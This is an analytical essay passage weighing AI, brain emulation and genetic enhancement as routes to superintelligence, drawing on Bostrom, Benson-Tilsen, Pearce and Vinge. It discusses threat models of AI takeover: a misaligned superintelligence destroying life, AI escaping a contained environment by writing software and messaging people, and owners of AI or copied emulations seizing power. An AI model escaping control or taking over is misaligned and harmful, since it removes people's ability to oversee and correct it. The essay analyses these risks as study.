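The usual reply to fears of suppression is that no single mind or owner would be able to suppress anything. If ten companies had superintelligent AI and nine refused to offer uploading, the tenth could sell it to everyone who wanted it. If one country banned genetic enhancement, another might encourage it for that reason. In the economy Hanson describes, firms constantly copy and depend on each other, so one project would have little power to decide what the rest of the world may build. Even a monopoly doesn't always lead to suppression. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

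How well this reply works depends on how fast the leader is moving. Suppose a second laboratory is six months behind when the first reaches a breakthrough. If the breakthrough doubles the leader's pace, the leader will have made another year's worth of progress, at the old rate, by the time the second laboratory reaches the same point. If it makes the leader ten times faster, the gap will be five years' worth. Alexander (2025), in *My takeaways from AI 2027*, considers a transition to superintelligence that takes about a year and needs only better software. He expects the first country to make such a transition to gain a decisive advantage, with openly available models too far behind to act as a check.

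Competition also protects a route only if some competitor benefits from pursuing that route. Uploading might have many customers, at least while people still had money to spend. But if AI systems did all the valuable work, a company that paid to enhance its human staff would fall behind one that bought more chips.

Vinge asked what the "unit of natural selection" would be in the new era, and thought the answer might matter more than anything else for long-term optimism. If individual AIs competed for chips, the ones best at getting chips would spread, whatever they did to everyone else. If whole societies competed, each containing many kinds of mind, they might do better when their members cooperated, as the cells of a body do. Competition among several owners would make it harder for any one of them to close off the other routes, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone kept them open.

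### What each form puts at risk

The main danger of an AI explosion is that people lose control of it. Pearce sets out the reasoning of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, which rests on the orthogonality thesis that a mind's intelligence does not determine its goals. A superintelligent machine's main goal could therefore be to make paperclips, and it might turn everything within reach into them, destroying all life on Earth as a side effect. Pearce calls outcomes in which machines displace humans "replacement" and contrasts them with "fusion", in which people merge with machines through implants and uploading.

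Pearce doubts that digital machines could replace us. He compares the idea to characters in a computer simulation becoming superintelligent, outwitting the people running it and taking over the world outside. He accepts that this is hard to rule out but thinks the practical obstacles might be impossible to overcome. His comparison underrates AI, because AI systems already write software and exchange messages with people, so they aren't sealed inside a simulated world.

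An AI that obeyed its owners would still be dangerous. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate risk from takeover by the AI itself. Someone who seized power this way would have good reason to enhance their own mind and keep everyone else from doing the same.

Emulations would start out with human motives, but Bostrom has doubts about whether this would make them safer. Grace summarises his reasons in *Superintelligence 27*, her notes on a later part of his book. A crude copy might be good enough to do a job without keeping the original person's values. Nobody knows how an edited copy would behave, and even an unedited copy might not be safe, because many people aren't very nice.

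The greater danger is that emulations would concentrate power in their owners. Every ruler so far has needed many people to work, fight and administer the country, and those people could refuse. An owner of emulations could copy one loyal official a million times and delete any copy that objected. If the copies are conscious, they could also be the main victims of that power.

The main worry about enhanced humans is inequality. Parents who could afford enhancement would have more capable children, who would probably earn more and could buy still better enhancement for their own children. Searle imagined a society split by class, in which the poor used cheap genetic selection while the rich bought implants. On present evidence, implants would be the worse choice, since the best speech implants are much slower than talking.

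A small enhanced group might also use its abilities to escape the rules that bind everyone else. Vinge thought sudden, extreme enhancement would be unsafe because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but genetic enhancement can't be sudden. For 20 years or more, unenhanced adults would run the schools, courts and governments around the first enhanced children, and they could widen access or stop the programme. Inequality can do terrible harm and last for generations, but a society can still try to correct it, which would be impossible after a loss of control that killed everyone.

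### Bostrom's second transition

Bostrom argued, as Grace reports in *Superintelligence 27*, that developing emulation before AI might only postpone the dangers of AI, even if emulation is less dangerous. Someone, perhaps the emulations themselves, could still build superintelligent AI. The world would then face a second transition, from emulations to AI, after surviving the first.

Bostrom saw several ways emulations could make the second transition safer. They would already be numerous and fast, so the arrival of AI would be less of a shock. The gap in ability between the AI and the minds trying to control it would be smaller. The group that led in emulation would also have a longer lead over its rivals, so it might be able to develop AI without being rushed. But that lead would also create a danger by concentrating power in the group.

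A made-up example shows how large these benefits would have to be. Suppose that building AI directly carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, while the transition to emulations carries a 10% risk. Developing emulations first would then have to nearly halve the risk from AI, to below about 11%, for the chance of getting through both transitions safely to exceed the 80% chance with AI alone.

Trying to build emulations might also lead first to brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, AI. In his article for The Conversation, Bostrom called this an undesirable path because programmers could succeed without fully understanding what they were building. Suppose half the attempts at emulation led to neuromorphic AI instead, with a 30% risk of catastrophe, and the other half produced emulations, which themselves carried a 10% risk. The overall risk would be at least 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10%, or 20%. Aiming for emulation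 would then be no safer than building AI directly, even if emulations later removed all the danger from AI.

Bostrom concluded that developing emulation first would probably make the first transition less risky, but that the effect on total risk was unclear. Grace also questioned whether a transition to emulations would be slower than one to AI. It could easily be abrupt, since an emulation missing one essential part might do nothing useful, while a complete one could do almost any desk job.

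### The case for enhancing people first

Enhanced humans would also face a second transition if they went on to build AI. Bostrom accepted this in 2014, but thought it would be better on balance for the people in charge to be more competent when that transition came, even if it came sooner.

In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human enhancement, makes a more recent case for human intelligence amplification (HIA). He uses the term for any way of making people smarter, but mostly has genetic methods in mind. He believes that the first AI to surpass people in general intelligence will kill everyone unless researchers have worked out how to give it safe goals, which he considers extremely hard. He hopes that much smarter people could solve this problem or find another way to avoid the catastrophe. According to Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky also regards enhanced humans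 as one of the main ways to avoid it, assuming that someone has managed to delay AI.

One of his arguments uses the reversal test. If making people less intelligent would not reduce the danger, and our present level is unlikely to be exactly the safest one, then making people more intelligent probably would reduce it. He admits this isn't a proof. The first step is especially weak for this danger, because people who weren't clever enough to design computer chips would be in no danger from AI.

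A stronger argument is that extra intelligence should help people trying to build a safe AI more than it helps reckless developers. Building an AI that does great good is harder than building one that does great harm, just as surgery is harder than injuring a patient with a knife. A project that aims only for a powerful AI can learn from each failure, but one that needs a safe AI might not survive its first serious mistake, so it has to get more right by thinking ahead.

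He also argues that millions of geniuses working on cures for diseases would weaken the public case for building AI. This might persuade some voters, but companies also want AI because they can copy it in minutes and run it all night, which they can't do with a genius.

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen lists ways enhancement could make things worse. Very intelligent people might be drawn to AI research, as many are now. New ideas could greatly speed up that research but help regulation less, because regulation takes a lot of explanation, negotiation and time for people to change their minds. A government that saw a rival enhancing its population without sharing the method might rush to build AI to avoid falling behind. He assumes enhancement would be open to everyone, because he thinks restricting it would be largely unworkable and ethically hard to justify. He accepts that open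 access might be harder to defend than restricted access as a way to reduce the danger from AI. But in the first essay he argues that wide access would help the majority keep a dangerous minority in check.

Faster thinking helps only if it changes whether dangerous AI or a method for making it safe comes first. Suppose dangerous AI is 20 years away and the safety method is 30 years away. If enhanced researchers double the speed of work on both, the times become 10 years and 15, and dangerous AI still comes first. They would have to speed up safety research more than one and a half times as much as AI research to reverse the order. Benson-Tilsen gives good reasons to expect safety research to speed up more, but nobody knows how much more.

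### Whether AI is too far ahead

A more immediate problem is that the enhanced people don't exist yet. A commenter on the 2026 forum post *New cause area human intelligence amplification* objected that an enhanced child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become a researcher, but AI might overtake people within 15. When someone raised the same objection in the comments on Benson-Tilsen's second essay, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen replied that there was quite a substantial chance of having enough time.

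Benson-Tilsen answers the objection in a 2026 *FAQ*. He concedes that genetic enhancement will be almost totally useless if the dangerous kind of AI arrives within 15 years, but he doesn't think anyone should be confident that it will arrive that soon. In his view, current AI systems get most of their abilities from examples people produced, and still learn much less from each example than people do. He also doubts that writing code faster will speed up the kinds of research that matter most. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled is evidence against him, though METR's index mainly covers tasks with answers that are easy to check.

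He then argues that speeding up enhancement is worthwhile even if dangerous AI will probably arrive first. Suppose there is a fixed chance each year that such an AI appears, and that enhanced people will have made the world safe by year 50. If extra effort brought that date forward to year 40, it would save the world in every case where the AI would have appeared between those years. Benson-Tilsen works this out for yearly chances of 5% and 10%, and the same formula covers slower progress:

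| Chance of dangerous AI each year | Chance of none in 25 years | Chance of none in 40 years | Chance of none in 50 years | Gain from being ready 10 years sooner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 60% | 45% | 36% | 8 percentage points |
| 5% | 28% | 13% | 8% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | 7% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 1 percentage point |

Lowering the chance of everyone dying by even one percentage point would be an enormous gain, and he is right that few people work on this. But on the same figures, enhancement is unlikely to come first. If dangerous AI has a 5% chance of appearing each year, there is an 87% chance that it appears before year 40. The gain also depends on the enhanced people solving the problem once they grow up.

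Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doesn't expect it to be much quicker. Genetic researchers can learn from the DNA and abilities of people already alive, while someone testing a new treatment on an adult brain might wait a year for a single result. He says he would consider switching to adult enhancement if there were an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

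### What AI's lead means for each order

AI is already speeding up AI research, while the other routes have barely begun, so an AI explosion would probably come first if nobody intervened. Whether it left room for uploads and enhanced people would depend on the goals of the AI or of whoever controlled it. People who want the other forms would have to influence those goals before the explosion, while they still had some power to do so.

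Emulation would come first only if AI stalled for decades while brain mapping kept advancing without much help from better AI. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation would take longer than genetic enhancement and be very dangerous. Bostrom's second transition is therefore unlikely to happen in the order he described. Emulation is more likely to come after superintelligent AI, if it comes at all, and the AI or its owners would then decide who could copy whom.

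Enhanced humans could come first only if governments held AI back for a generation. Benson-Tilsen wants a halt to AI progress as well as faster enhancement, and he points out that a halt would be wasted unless people used the time to find a lasting solution. Governments could detect the largest AI projects by their chips, power use and heat. They would find it much harder to stop someone from developing a better algorithm on an ordinary computer, and each new algorithm might reduce the number of chips a banned project needed. A halt that began today would have to last until about 2050 for enhanced children born now to start work. It would have to last longer for children with the far stronger enhancement Benson-Tilsen hopes for, because nobody can yet provide it.
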